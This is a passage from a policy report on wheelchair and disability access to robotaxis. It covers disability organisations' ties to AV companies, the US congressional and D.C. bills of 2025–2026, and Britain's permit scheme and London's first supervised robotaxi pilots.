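Heuser interviewed eight people in early 2024. Seven represented disability organisations, and the eighth, a power-wheelchair user, had worked on accessibility for an AV company. Five of the eight had a disability and three had ridden in a robotaxi. Three sat on a company's accessibility committee, and five of the organisations had held events that an AV company sponsored. Heuser kept the answers confidential so that people could speak honestly without putting their organisations' funding at risk.

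Nearly all the interviewees raised the lack of wheelchair access, but they disagreed about whether the state should require it. A leader of a Bay Area group that organises disabled people politically thought companies should not expand until their cars were accessible. The head of a national association of independent living centres (local organisations that help disabled people live in their own homes), who was quadriplegic and used a wheelchair, opposed minimum requirements. This interviewee said "there's dignity in risk" and distrusted rules that non-disabled legislators wrote to protect people they considered frail.

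The same person trusted Cruise because it had included disabled people from the start and was building an accessible car. Cruise had already halted the Origin by then, and General Motors cancelled it soon after Heuser's study came out. Cruise may well have been sincere, but a voluntary commitment lasts only as long as the company can afford it and wants to keep it.

Heuser found that opponents of regulation tended to trust AV companies, and that many had worked with them and liked the experience. People who already like the technology are more likely to join its committees, so eight interviews cannot show whether working with the companies created that trust. Some of those closest to the companies still wanted rules. The former industry worker favoured regulation so that people with the most severe disabilities would not be left out. The director of a Bay Area organisation that had worked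 with a company was satisfied with its outreach, but told Heuser that "Corporate America doesn't do the right thing unless they're pressured" and wanted a basic duty to provide alternative transport for anyone who could not use the cars.

An organisation for adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities priced a Waymo trip from its office to the interviewee's home at about $25, which some 90 per cent of the people it served could not afford. Many also had no smartphone or bank card. Its representative had asked Waymo to let riders name a second person, such as a support worker, whom staff could call if the rider did not understand them. Waymo had not done so by the time of the interview. The Bay Area director described a ride to San Francisco's Chinatown that ended a third of a mile short because of police activity, leaving a distance the director could not walk.

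Two interviewees cared more about better public transport than about accessible robotaxis. One feared that robotaxis would take passengers from buses and trains, and suggested taxing robotaxi rides to support public transport. Both interviewees learned only at meetings with city agencies that the CPUC set no accessibility requirements. Most advocacy organisations do not have enough staff to follow AV regulation, which helps explain why few appear in the CPUC's records.

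### Sponsors, advisory networks and AAPD's scorecard

Waymo works with disability organisations through its Accessibility Network, which began in 2022 with 13 member organisations. Cruise had a similar Accessibility Council. Companies also sponsor events, pay for research and fund programmes that disability organisations run.

The best-known of these programmes is We Will Ride, AAPD's AV coalition. AAPD previously listed Cruise and Waymo as sponsors on the coalition's page, and now lists Uber, Waymo and Zoox. AAPD aims to form "authentic and reciprocal partnerships" with the companies and to give their designers advice from several disability organisations at once.

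The membership has changed too. Each version lists ten organisations, and both include AAPD, DREDF, the two national blind membership organisations and PVA. The earlier list also had the National Association of the Deaf, the Autistic Self Advocacy Network and The Arc, which works on intellectual and developmental disabilities. The current list replaces these three with the American Foundation for the Blind, Easterseals and the National Disability Institute. The coalition no longer includes an organisation devoted mainly to deaf people or to people with intellectual disabilities, two groups whose needs in a driverless car are easy to overlook.

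AAPD announced an accessibility scorecard in July 2019, on the 29th anniversary of the ADA, and published its first progress report a year later. It used 29 criteria to track whether carmakers were moving towards a vehicle for people with a wide range of disabilities, including power-wheelchair users. Further reports followed in 2021 and 2022, when AAPD expanded its coverage beyond the major carmakers and AV companies. The 2025–2026 edition also covers AV operators and ride-hailing companies, and examines accessible design, testing with disabled people and public accountability.

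The scorecard relies on a survey of the companies. Their answers can reveal plans that outsiders would not see, but the companies have an interest in describing those plans favourably. A promised prototype is also worth much less to a rider than a car on the road. The scorecard now covers AV operators and ride-hailing firms, so AAPD is assessing the kinds of company that pay for its AV work. Readers should know about this conflict of interest, and AAPD publishes the sponsors' names. Showing that the money had influenced the scores would require evidence about the scores themselves.

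AAPD's overall view of wheelchair access has hardly changed. On its earlier page, AAPD said carmakers had yet to produce a purpose-built light vehicle physically accessible to all disabled people, including wheelchair users. On its current page, it says the same of carmakers in North America. It still believes that "substantive, constructive engagement" can lead to such a vehicle.

### "Merely a talking point"

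Carol Tyson, DREDF's government affairs liaison, told the National Council on Disability in August 2025 that the industry had used the prospect of better access for all disabled people as "merely a talking point". She said companies had paid for research and set up disability advisory councils but had failed to make wheelchair-accessible vehicles a priority. She accepted that disability organisations can have an impact by working alongside the industry, but DREDF wanted a legal requirement and had chosen instead to work with safety, consumer and civil rights groups on a set of principles for Congress.

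Mara Mills, a historian of media and disability, uses the term "assistive pretext" for cases in which developers justify a technology by its promised benefits to disabled people while pursuing other uses or markets. Robotaxis fit this description only in part. Companies cite disabled people when they ask for permits and mainly serve the general public, but blind passengers do ride in the cars. The term better fits the treatment of wheelchair users, because claims about disabled people in general help companies get permits for cars that many disabled people cannot enter.

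The technology researcher Rua Williams's phrase "disability diversion" suggests a related worry that talk about disabled beneficiaries can draw attention away from other objections to a technology. In San Diego, for example, the benefits to blind riders were real but did not address the transport agency's concern about stalled cars delaying paratransit.

Supporters of engagement can point to design changes such as Waymo's pick-up sounds and text chat, which blind and deaf people's organisations advised on. The former industry worker in Heuser's study had advised engineers on how to secure a wheelchair. Early advice like this can still affect a vehicle's floor and doors, whereas regulators usually hold hearings after the company has chosen its car.

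AAPD takes company money but has still asked for binding rules. It signed CCD's 2025 letter to Congress, and in 2026 it joined DREDF in welcoming the Washington, D.C. bill on taxis and ride-hailing. DREDF belongs to AAPD's company-funded coalition and also criticises the companies. The harder problem with working with companies is that they decide which advice to follow. Waymo added a sound and a chat function to the cars it already had. A wheelchair-accessible robotaxi needed a different vehicle, and the only company in San Francisco that had started building one abandoned it.

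## Congress, Washington D.C. and Nevada, 2025–2026

By mid-November 2026, neither Congress nor the Council of Washington, D.C., had passed any of the accessibility rules that California's regulators had left out. The main autonomous-vehicle bill in the House omitted even the modest disability provisions that both parties had included in their 2023 drafts. A draft of the D.C. bill set dates for wheelchair-accessible robotaxis, but the bill failed in committee amid a dispute about jobs and public safety. In Nevada, an activist argued that Waymo was already breaking the law.

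### CCD's requests and the House bill

In December 2025, the Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities (CCD) wrote to the House and Senate committees, still working from the 2023 drafts by Bob Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat. Both drafts banned discrimination in licensing, set up an advisory council, and offered exemptions from safety standards for vehicles that improved disabled people's access to transport. Latta's also required manufacturers to cover accessibility in their safety assessments. CCD asked Congress to keep these provisions and strengthen most of them. It also asked for money and staff, including disabled experts, for the Department of Transportation and the Access Board.

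CCD had changed its position on two points. In 2023 it had asked Congress to "consider" reserving the disability exemption for vehicles that all disabled people could use. It now wrote that vehicles under this exemption "must be accessible for all people with disabilities". It had become more flexible on public transport. CCD had long opposed exemptions for driverless buses and shuttles unless they were fully accessible, but in December it encouraged Congress to permit exemptions for public transport vehicles. Transit agencies have clear duties under the ADA, which makes them a natural market for accessible AVs, and CCD did not want developers to lose that market. It also feared that robotaxis would draw passengers away from buses. When ridership falls, agencies may cut routes, along with the door-to-door vans that the ADA requires alongside them.

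Latta's new bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, came before a House subcommittee in February. The day before the vote, CCD told the subcommittee that the bill did not address access or safety for disabled passengers. The table compares CCD's two letters with the substitute text that the subcommittee's chairman, Gus Bilirakis, offered for the vote.

| Issue | CCD, December 2025 | CCD, February 2026 | SELF DRIVE Act substitute |
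|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Ban discrimination in licensing and insurance | Ban discrimination in licensing | Nothing |
| Wheelchair rulemaking | Safety standards for ramps and automated restraints | The same; research alone is not enough | Nothing |
| HMI | A binding rule on accessible interfaces | The same, for sensory, cognitive and physical disabilities | No accessibility rule |
| Advisory council | Necessary, with disability members | Congress should consider one | Nothing |
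| Arbitration | Ban forced arbitration | Limit it for disabled passengers and pedestrians | Nothing |
| Preemption | Let states and cities set higher access requirements | No separate request | States may not ban the sale of AVs that have a safety case |

The criticism in the Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities' *Letter for the Record* (2026) was accurate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026) names accessibility as a goal in its opening statement of purpose, alongside road safety and American jobs, but no later clause requires it. The amendment later mentions wheelchair users as people near the road whom the car must detect.

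The bill would let a manufacturer sell an AV only after preparing a "safety case", a set of claims, arguments and evidence that the design is safe. The safety case would have to cover topics including braking, sensors, hazard analysis and cybersecurity, but not whether a disabled passenger can use the vehicle. CCD wanted it to cover accessibility.

This omission could matter most in an emergency. A driverless car would have to let an occupant order it to stop safely and then get out. The text does not require a control that a blind passenger can find or that someone with little hand movement can work. It also does not require a way for wheelchair users to unfasten their chairs and lower a ramp. A touchscreen button would apparently comply. Another House bill, the SAFE Exit Act, would require a manual release on cars with electronic door latches, according to the House Committee on Energy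 and Commerce's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026). That would help many people after a power failure, but not those who cannot pull a handle.

CCD had also asked for crash reports to record harm to disabled passengers, their service animals and their equipment. The bill's crash database would record injuries and whether the crash involved a pedestrian or cyclist, but the bill would not require it to record disability. If a sudden stop broke a passenger's power wheelchair and nobody went to hospital, the company might not have to report it.

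The stop-and-exit clause may explain why the disability exemption disappeared. Under the 2023 drafts, a company that wanted to leave out the steering wheel could seek an exemption by citing disabled passengers. The 2026 text would prevent NHTSA from requiring manual controls in any driverless car that has the stop-and-exit system, so companies would no longer need the exemption or the argument about disabled passengers to leave out the wheel. The text would also let the Department of Transportation authorise companies to carry the public in test vehicles that do not meet the safety standards. The department could cap the number of vehicles, their mileage or their revenue, but the bill does not mention access as a condition.

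The loss of the licensing clause is harder to explain, because the clause would have cost companies almost nothing. A separate licensing bill was pending in the House transportation committee, so the sponsors may have left the subject to that bill. But Latta and Dingell had both included the clause in 2023.

The new text's preemption clause was narrower than the one that had worried CCD. Latta's 2023 draft would have displaced state and local rules on the design, construction or performance of AVs. The 2026 version would stop states and cities from prohibiting, "in whole or in part", the manufacture or sale of an AV that has a safety case. A city rule that a fifth of every robotaxi fleet must have ramps does not ban the sale of any vehicle, so it would have a fair chance of surviving, though companies could still challenge it. The bill's list of state powers that it leaves alone, such as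 traffic law, insurance and consumer protection, does not include accessibility or civil rights law. The bill protects state powers over the operation of vehicles only where these are "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of an AV, and a ramp is part of a vehicle's design.

Perhaps the most far-reaching demand in the February letter was a ban on disability discrimination by AV companies, which the bill does not include. CCD thought such a ban could apply to companies that fail to provide wheelchair-accessible rides or serve wheelchair users much more slowly. The ban would close the ADA's gap for companies that run only ordinary cars.

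The subcommittee forwarded the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. Dingell had withdrawn her sponsorship and voted no, and preemption was one of the points in dispute (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Members offered three amendments and withdrew them all (Coyle, 2026). Dingell still expected both parties to agree on a law eventually. Restoring the disability provisions from 2023 would have been an easy way to win some Democratic support, but it would not have settled the dispute over state powers.

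### The National Federation of the Blind and the licensing bill

The Senate Commerce Committee held its own hearing on self-driving cars on 4 February. It said in the announcement that AVs could "significantly expand mobility and independence for people with disabilities", and the Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities (2026) quoted this passage to the senators.

Two days before the hearing, the National Federation of the Blind (NFB), which signed neither of CCD's letters, sent its own *Letter to Senate Commerce, Science, and Technology Committee leaders* (2026). The NFB's president, Mark Riccobono, asked for an "urgently needed" national AV framework to be included in the surface transportation bill, which funds roads and public transport for several years at a time. He wrote that many NFB members had already ridden in driverless cars and that the industry needed "regulatory certainty"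 to expand. The only protection he asked the committee to add was a ban on requiring a driving licence to hail or use a fully autonomous vehicle.

The NFB had good reason to hurry. Its members can use the existing cars, and where robotaxis do not run, they still depend on drivers who may refuse a guide dog. But if Congress passed a framework on those terms, wheelchair users would have to ask for a second law after the industry had already got what it wanted.

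Riccobono's model for the licensing protection was the AV Accessibility Act, which Representatives Greg Stanton (Democrat) and Brian Mast (Republican) introduced in July 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Autonomous Vehicle Accessibility Act* (2025) is weaker than he described. It forbids states to discriminate against "a qualified individual with a disability" when issuing AV licences. Under the ADA, people are "qualified" only if they meet a programme's essential requirements, with reasonable modifications where necessary. A state could therefore require every AV user to hold a licence and argue that eyesight is essential. The argument would be weak for a car that needs no human help, but a blind person might have to go to court to defeat it. The 2024 version, as the Office of Rep. Stanton described it, dealt directly with the right to ride as a passenger. CCD's suggested clause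 has much the same weakness as the 2025 bill, because it also bans discrimination in issuing licences rather than the requirement to have one.

The AV Accessibility Act's other main provision authorises $5 million for a National Academies study of pavements, kerbs and pick-up zones, to make it easier for disabled people to find and board robotaxis. Despite its title, the Act does nothing to make the vehicles themselves accessible. PolicySoup's tracking page, *H.R. 4419 (119th) Congressional Activities*, listed the bill as still in a House subcommittee.

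The study proposed in Stanton and Mast's bill has advanced further in Congress than the licensing clause. The BUILD America 250 Act, the House transportation committee's surface transportation bill, would require a study of infrastructure changes for AV accessibility, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*. This requirement probably came from Stanton and Mast's bill, since the subject is so similar. But *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) lists no licensing protection for AV passengers in its summary of the Act.

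### Three years to study wheelchair securement

Another bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, does include a section for wheelchair users. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill by 48 votes to 1 on 21 May 2026 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House*, 2026). The text prepared for that meeting would require NHTSA to study whether automated wheelchair securement can feasibly be built into motor vehicles (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389*, 2026). The agency would have to consult university transport research centres and report to Congress within three years of enactment. The section does not require NHTSA to consult wheelchair users during the study or to write a rule afterwards.

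NHTSA already knows much about feasibility from the Michigan docking study it commissioned. The remaining problems are more specific, such as seat belt fit and the lack of an agreed side-impact test. CCD supported the section on securement but told the House subcommittee that research alone would not ensure wheelchair users could travel independently in AVs. It wanted Congress to order a rule.

The bill defines automated securement as a system that uses "a universal docking interface geometry standard", the coupling that the Michigan engineers tested. Naming the coupling in federal law might encourage wheelchair makers to fit it. But the definition could make the study too narrow, because NHTSA might leave out docks that hold chairs without the special tubes.

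If Congress passed the bill in 2027, the report would be due in 2030. NHTSA took almost six years to turn the 2011 law on quiet cars into a safety standard. If Congress or the agency then decided to write a securement standard, the same pace would mean finishing it around 2036.

The bill would also give national disability organisations places on a working group that would advise on how to teach the public the difference between partly and fully automated cars. The group would disband once it had reported. CCD had asked for a council that would work directly on safety and accessibility.

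### The bills after the midterms, and what NHTSA did meanwhile

Both Energy and Commerce bills were meant to become part of the surface transportation package. The transportation committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act 62 to 2 on 22 May. In June, Peters and colleagues wrote that the Energy and Commerce committee had reached no bipartisan agreement on the SELF DRIVE Act, although its leaders were still trying to get the bill into the package.

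That bill's AV rules cover commercial vehicles such as driverless lorries and buses, not robotaxis. It would require a human operator on board when a vehicle carries hazardous materials or mainly children. For public transport, it would let the Department of Transportation decide whether the people who supervise driverless vehicles need extra training or licences. Disabled bus passengers have a separate reason to want staff on board, because the ADA requires transport workers to help with ramps and wheelchair straps. CCD had asked for research into how employees on driverless transit vehicles could help passengers.

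After Democrats did well in the November midterms, public transport campaigners petitioned them to abandon the package. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the House transportation committee, replied that he would not start from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Disability organisations will then have another chance to change the text, but if Larsen starts from the existing bill, they will have to do so by amendment.

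Without waiting for Congress, NHTSA proposed in the first half of 2026 to free cars without manual controls from rules on gear displays, windscreen wipers and defrosters, the position of tyre labels, and brakes worked by hand or foot, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Each proposal dropped or adapted a rule written for a human driver. CCD had asked for any update to the safety standards to include disabled people's needs, but in Covington's account none of these proposals added anything that a disabled passenger needs.

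The agency also invited comments on Zoox's request for permission to charge for rides in its purpose-built robotaxi, and received more than a hundred by 10 April. The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), the American Association of People with Disabilities (AAPD) and United Spinal Association all supported Zoox, according to Covington. United Spinal's support is surprising, because many of the people it represents use wheelchairs and cannot ride in the vehicle without leaving them. All three organisations had signed CCD's December letter, which asked Congress to limit the disability exemption to vehicles that everyone could use.

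The two positions do not conflict in law. Zoox applied under the existing rules, which have no separate disability exemption. But supporting an exemption for an inaccessible vehicle makes it politically harder to insist that companies build accessible ones. Zoox also helps fund AAPD's AV coalition, which includes all three organisations. That does not prove money influenced their comments. They may have valued the rides for members who can move to a car seat, or hoped to influence the company's next vehicle. NHTSA granted the exemption, effective 31 July.

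In December 2025 the National Council on Disability (NCD), the federal advisory agency, reported that none of the autonomous vehicle (AV) companies it had interviewed planned to design or make a wheelchair-accessible AV. Its *Letter to DOT on accessible ground transportation recommendations* (2025) recommended that the Department of Transportation offer incentives through competitions or other funding, and encourage partnerships between AV companies and vehicle manufacturers. By June 2026 the NCD was recommending a firmer measure, a regulation requiring a set percentage of wheelchair-accessible vehicles in robotaxi fleets. The department had already tried prizes in its Inclusive Design Challenge, without getting an accessible robotaxi that could run without staff.

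The NCD also warned in December about robotaxi companies relying on other firms' human-driven vans to carry wheelchair users, as Waymo does in some cities. There are already too few of these vans, and the growth of Uber and Lyft has reduced the number of wheelchair-accessible taxis. If robotaxi companies hire vans from the same supply, other wheelchair users may find it harder to get one.

### Washington's taxis and Waymo's search for a vehicle

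Wheelchair users in Washington, D.C., would be especially exposed to this risk. Taxis provide about 96 per cent of the city's wheelchair-accessible rides, according to Jonathan Rogers, who runs its Department of For-Hire Vehicles. Taxis completed more than 166,000 such rides in 2025. The city requires taxi companies to make 20 per cent of their fleets wheelchair-accessible. It set no similar requirement for Uber and Lyft when it allowed them to operate more than a decade ago, which Rogers described to NOTUS as a "big flaw" in the law.

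Even with the taxis, disabled residents find it hard to get around. Kelly Mack expects most of the wheelchair-accessible Uber and Lyft rides she books to be cancelled. The city's paratransit vans must be booked at least a day ahead. Mack and her husband once went to the airport a day before an early flight because the service could not guarantee them an accessible vehicle. Claire Stanley of the American Council of the Blind (ACB) finds paratransit slow because shared journeys can turn a 20-minute trip into an hour.

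Stanley therefore welcomed a D.C. Council bill to let companies operate up to 200 AVs in the city. For an adult who has never been able to drive, she said, "you feel that freedom and that autonomy". The version the Council discussed at its hearing did not require any of the cars to be wheelchair-accessible. Heidi Case, a wheelchair user and campaigner, said she supported other disabled people getting what they needed but wanted the bill to cover everyone. Blind supporters and wheelchair users broadly agreed that accessible robotaxis would be a good thing, and ACB had signed both of CCD's letters asking for federal rules on ramps and securement. They differed over whether the city should admit robotaxis before companies could carry wheelchair users.

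Waymo told the hearing that it does not make vehicles and had found no suitable electric one. Rogers thought this "a little ironic", because taxi companies are small businesses that do not own most of their cars and still have to meet the 20 per cent rule. His comparison is fair on responsibility and money, since Waymo can afford more than a local taxi firm. It is weaker on engineering, because a taxi has a driver who can fasten the wheelchair by hand. Rogers's reply is therefore a good argument for making Waymo provide an accessible service from the start, with human drivers if necessary, but it does not show that Waymo could buy a wheelchair-accessible AV today.

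Waymo told NOTUS that it was "actively assessing" how to provide accessible vehicles alongside its driverless fleet. A Tesla representative testified that Tesla was trying to develop a purpose-built wheelchair-accessible AV. If Tesla put one on the road, other companies would find it much harder to say that nobody can make one. But Cruise built a working prototype before General Motors cancelled the project, so Washington could not safely rely on a vehicle still in development.

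The city also had to consider the effect on taxi companies, whose accessible cars provide nearly all of its wheelchair rides. If robotaxis took many of their other passengers, the companies would have less income to keep those cars running.

By November the Council had a draft that would have required wheelchair-accessible AVs from 2032 or earlier, and 20 per cent by 2034, the same share that taxis have to meet. The draft was a compromise. Blind residents would have had robotaxis well before wheelchair users could board them, but companies would have had a date to plan for, which neither House bill would give them. The draft did not get through committee, so neither group got what it would have provided. Collins (2026) reported in mid-November, in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*, that activists and council members were debating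 job losses and public safety. As with the Senate's AV START Act in 2018, it seems that the disability provisions failed with a bill that was in trouble for other reasons.

A separate bill on taxis and ride-hailing got further. It would give disability advocates at least half the seats on the regulator's advisory committee. It passed its first Council vote, and a final vote was expected on 15 December. The bill may help wheelchair users sooner than any AV law could, because it covers services that already operate in the city.

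### Enforcing the law that already exists

Mack wanted the Council to write an access requirement into the AV bill because leaving it out would mean "putting the onus on my community to litigate". Washington's experience with Uber supports her argument. According to NOTUS, a 2024 settlement in a disability discrimination lawsuit required Uber to give drivers incentives to provide wheelchair-accessible rides. Mack still expects most of her Uber drivers to cancel.

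In August 2026, the disability activist Kelsey Brickl filed a petition over Waymo's permit in Nevada, claiming that the company's rollout violated accessibility law, according to Fitzgerald's article on the Nevada launch. Challenging a permit gives a company a stronger reason to respond than suing over a refused ride, because the company cannot operate without the permit. The challenger also does not have to wait for a legislature to act. But a regulator can enforce only duties already in law, and the ADA alone would not be enough because of its gap for ordinary cars.

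## Britain's permit scheme for driverless taxis, 2018–2026

Britain wrote provisions for disabled passengers into its permit law while American campaigners were still asking for accessibility duties that a regulator could enforce. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, officials must consider what could be learned from a proposed service about serving disabled people, and the company must publish what it does for them. The Act does not require officials or the company to ensure that a wheelchair user can get into the car. London's first robotaxi service began in September 2026 under older licensing law, so neither duty applies to it.

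### The Law Commissions' review

The permit scheme grew out of a review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, independent bodies that recommend changes to the law. The review ran from 2018 to January 2022. In a 2019 consultation on passenger services, the commissions asked about national minimum standards of accessibility.

British taxi law, including the parts that protect disabled people, assumes that there is a driver. Drivers of taxis and private hire vehicles (cars that passengers must book in advance, such as Ubers) have a legal duty to carry guide dogs and give disabled passengers reasonable help. Disabled people who took part in research by TRL, a transport research company, worried about losing this help. TRL's *The impact of automated transport on disabled people* reports that they relied on drivers to assist them physically, give them information,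 enforce rules and help in an emergency. They also feared that they might need a licence to use a private driverless vehicle, a problem that the National Federation of the Blind had raised with Congress.

Parliament set up the Disabled Persons Transport Advisory Committee (DPTAC) in 1985 to advise the Transport Secretary on disabled people's needs in public transport. *The Disabled Persons Transport Advisory Committee annual report 2024 to 2025* (2025) describes DPTAC as a "critical friend" to the transport department. The committee worked on automated vehicles in 2023–24, when the bill was before Parliament, but by then it had been close to its minimum membership for several years. It later advised officials on the passenger pilots. Its influence is hard to trace because its list of work includes only a single line on this advice.

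### A duty to learn about accessibility

A company with a permit does not need a taxi, private hire or bus licence for the service. The permit specifies the area, the vehicles, the period and any conditions. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which also supervises lorry and bus operators, handles applications on behalf of the Transport Secretary.

Section 87 of the Act contains both provisions on disabled passengers. Before granting a permit, the authority must "have regard to" whether the permit is likely to lead to "an improvement in the understanding" of how to design and provide such services for older or disabled people. Any permit it grants must require the company to publish reports, in particular on the steps the company takes to meet those passengers' needs.

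Section 87 is about learning how to make services accessible, which is different from requiring them to be accessible. Suppose one company applies to run ordinary saloon cars and study how well spoken directions help blind passengers, while another applies to run vans with familiar ramps and an attendant. Only the vans could carry someone in a power wheelchair, but the saloon car application might do better under section 87 because its study would teach officials something new. The authority must only "have regard to" this point, meaning take it into account, so it could still decide either application on other grounds.

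The reporting condition has more force, because a company that breaks it commits an infringement and may have to pay a penalty. But a company would comply if it truthfully reported that it had improved its app and had no wheelchair-accessible cars.

The Act also lets the authority attach other obligations to a permit. Ministers could therefore require ramps, or an equivalent service for wheelchair users, without going back to Parliament. In March 2024 a House of Commons committee considered a new clause that would have let ministers make regulations about accessibility information for disabled passengers, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 85* (2024). The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has no such section.

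A reasonable argument for learning first is that robotaxis could not yet carry wheelchair users without staff, so an immediate requirement might have kept out services that blind people could use. The argument against waiting is that companies in a hurry to launch tend to leave accessibility until later. TRL's *Impact of Automated Transport on Disabled People* gives the example of electric car chargers, whose designers neglected disabled drivers and left others to make expensive alterations. The Act's part on permits sets no date by which ministers must turn what they learn into a standard.

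### The 2025 consultation

In July 2025 the Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander (2025), told the UK Parliament that the accessibility of services would be "a factor" in permit decisions. This went a little further than the Act, which mentions only understanding how to serve disabled passengers. The consultation on the permit rules opened the same day and drew 169 responses by the end of September, including 84 from individuals and 25 from local authorities, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026). The department did not count disability organisations separately. It mentions "many accessibility organisations" among the 125 respondents who answered the question on accessibility, but not-for-profit organisations and interest groups together sent only 12 responses.

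The question was about what companies should publish on meeting older and disabled people's needs. Respondents also commented on whether the cars should be accessible, which the question did not cover. Some were concerned about whether every vehicle would take every type of wheelchair and whether disabled passengers would have enough time to get in and out. Others suggested step-free boarding and telephone booking.

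Respondents wanted the reports to include figures on waiting times, complaints and trips that used a ramp or lift. They also wanted yearly targets and evidence that disability organisations were continuously involved in testing and design. One local authority thought companies should name the groups they had consulted and explain "precisely how that feedback has influenced vehicle design". Such reports would provide evidence of those groups' influence, which is usually missing for features such as Waymo's melody. The department quotes respondents anonymously, so outsiders cannot tell which requests came from disability organisations.

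The government changed the draft regulations only to let companies share more information with emergency services. It used the responses on accessibility in guidance, which has no legal force, and promised to brief a new advisory panel on them. During the pilot period, permits for taxi-like services will require any safety driver to hold a taxi or private hire licence, which involves the same criminal record checks that other drivers undergo. The department made this condition binding to protect passengers from abuse, but set no binding condition requiring wheelchair access.

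The Department for Transport's guidance for applicants, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), asks for an accessibility plan. Companies should show how people with mobility problems will get in and out, including in an emergency, and what they will do for passengers with assistance dogs. They should also investigate problems that disabled people report. The guidance encourages, but does not require, companies to talk to disabled people before applying.

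An ordinary car could probably satisfy much of this, as it has in California. According to the guidance, vehicles without a driver's seat or manual controls are unlikely to get approval under the present rules. That would probably rule out a purpose-built vehicle like the accessible Origin, which General Motors cancelled. In the first pilots, officials will therefore probably learn mostly about cars designed for drivers.

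### Ten advisers without a vote

The Department for Transport recruited its Accessibility Advisory Panel in the winter of 2025–26. In its *Role Profile* (2025), the department asked for expertise in accessibility, lived experience of it, or both, and offered £150 per half-day. The panel's tasks are to help with guidance, advise on what companies should report, and give companies feedback on their published reports. Its work on guidance may lead to "indicative national minimum standards", which presumably would not be binding.

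The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, the government unit that runs the panel, lists ten members. Edward Trewhella and Rachael Mole also belong to DPTAC, and the Leeds transport lecturer Bryan Matthews used to. George Beard works at TRL, and Rebecca Posner directs research at the Research Institute for Disabled Consumers. Catherine Marris helped develop a standard for accessible car chargers. Robin Severs has a doctorate in accessible shared AVs, and Anuraj Varshney runs a health service that helps people return to driving. Rakhi Jain is a consultant who worked at Motability Operations, which leases cars to disabled people. Emma Vogelmann, a transport policy specialist, is the only member whose biography mentions being disabled, although others may be too.

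These people are well qualified, but they applied as individuals and three civil servants were to select them. None has to answer to the members of a disability organisation, so the panel does not replace the consultation that the UN disability convention requires.

The panel has no formal role in granting permits, and the government need not follow its advice. Members must not share papers outside their own organisations, so campaigners will find it hard to learn what the panel recommended. The department published its guidance for applicants on 31 March 2026, before the panel had met.

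### London's first robotaxis

In August 2026 Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's public transport and licenses its taxis, granted private hire licences for cars operated by Uber and the British company Wayve (Ingham, *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*, 2026). The approval covers up to 15 vehicles for a year (London Assembly, *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London*, 2026). Paying passengers began using the cars on 3 September. The cars are electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es (Lewis, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*, 2026). A licensed driver sits at the wheel, ready to take over, and remains legally responsible for the car.

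*Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that by early September no company had completed even the first stage of the permit scheme in London, although the scheme had been open since 15 May. Section 87 therefore does not apply to the Uber and Wayve service, and the companies need not report on disabled passengers. Their drivers still have the usual duties to carry guide dogs and help disabled passengers. The trial can show how well Wayve's software drives, but not how disabled passengers would manage without a driver.

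Inclusion London, a disability rights organisation, thought driverless taxis could both harm and help disabled people. Its representative Rensa Gaunt told Giles (2026), in *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'*, that many disabled people rely on drivers to find the taxi, carry luggage or use a wheelchair ramp. Train companies had already made help harder to get by cutting staff, and Gaunt did not want the same to happen with taxis. But some drivers unlawfully refuse guide dogs, "leaving us stranded", and Gaunt called no longer facing that risk "an exciting prospect".

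Rua Williams, the researcher who writes of "disability diversion", was less sure that driverless taxis would always accept guide dogs. The Act leaves some doubt because cars running under a permit do not legally count as private hire vehicles, so the specific duties on private hire drivers and operators appear not to cover them. The general ban on discrimination by service providers would still apply, and under the guidance, companies are expected to provide for assistance dogs. A permit condition on assistance dogs could remove the doubt.

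The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) pointed out that the cars on trial are not wheelchair-accessible and that the companies plan to run them without a driver to help older or disabled people get in. Joseph Wilk, an artist and programmer who works on disability and technology, told Giles that he had visited driverless research labs in Bristol and was surprised how little thought had gone into getting a wheelchair into the vehicle. London requires all black cabs, but not private hire cars, to take wheelchairs. If robotaxis took enough passengers from black cabs, London could lose accessible taxis, as Washington might.

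TfL could prevent this, because a taxi-like service cannot get a permit without the local licensing authority's consent. The Department for Transport (2026) says this follows the Law Commissions' recommendation. The government's guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), includes support for local accessibility among the matters they may consider, so TfL could apparently refuse consent because a fleet had no ramps. It would have six weeks to answer yes or no, with written reasons for a refusal. If it missed the deadline, it would count as having consented. TfL therefore needs to bargain over ramps or boarding help before the formal request arrives.

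By October TfL had not published its guidance on consent or given a date for it, so companies and disability organisations did not yet know what TfL would ask for. The Assembly committee wanted the guidance to require clear plans for accessibility, and the government to give TfL the power to issue permits itself. In *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, Kersley (2026) blamed the wider delay on infighting at TfL, a power struggle at City Hall and technical problems. The London cars still had drivers on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

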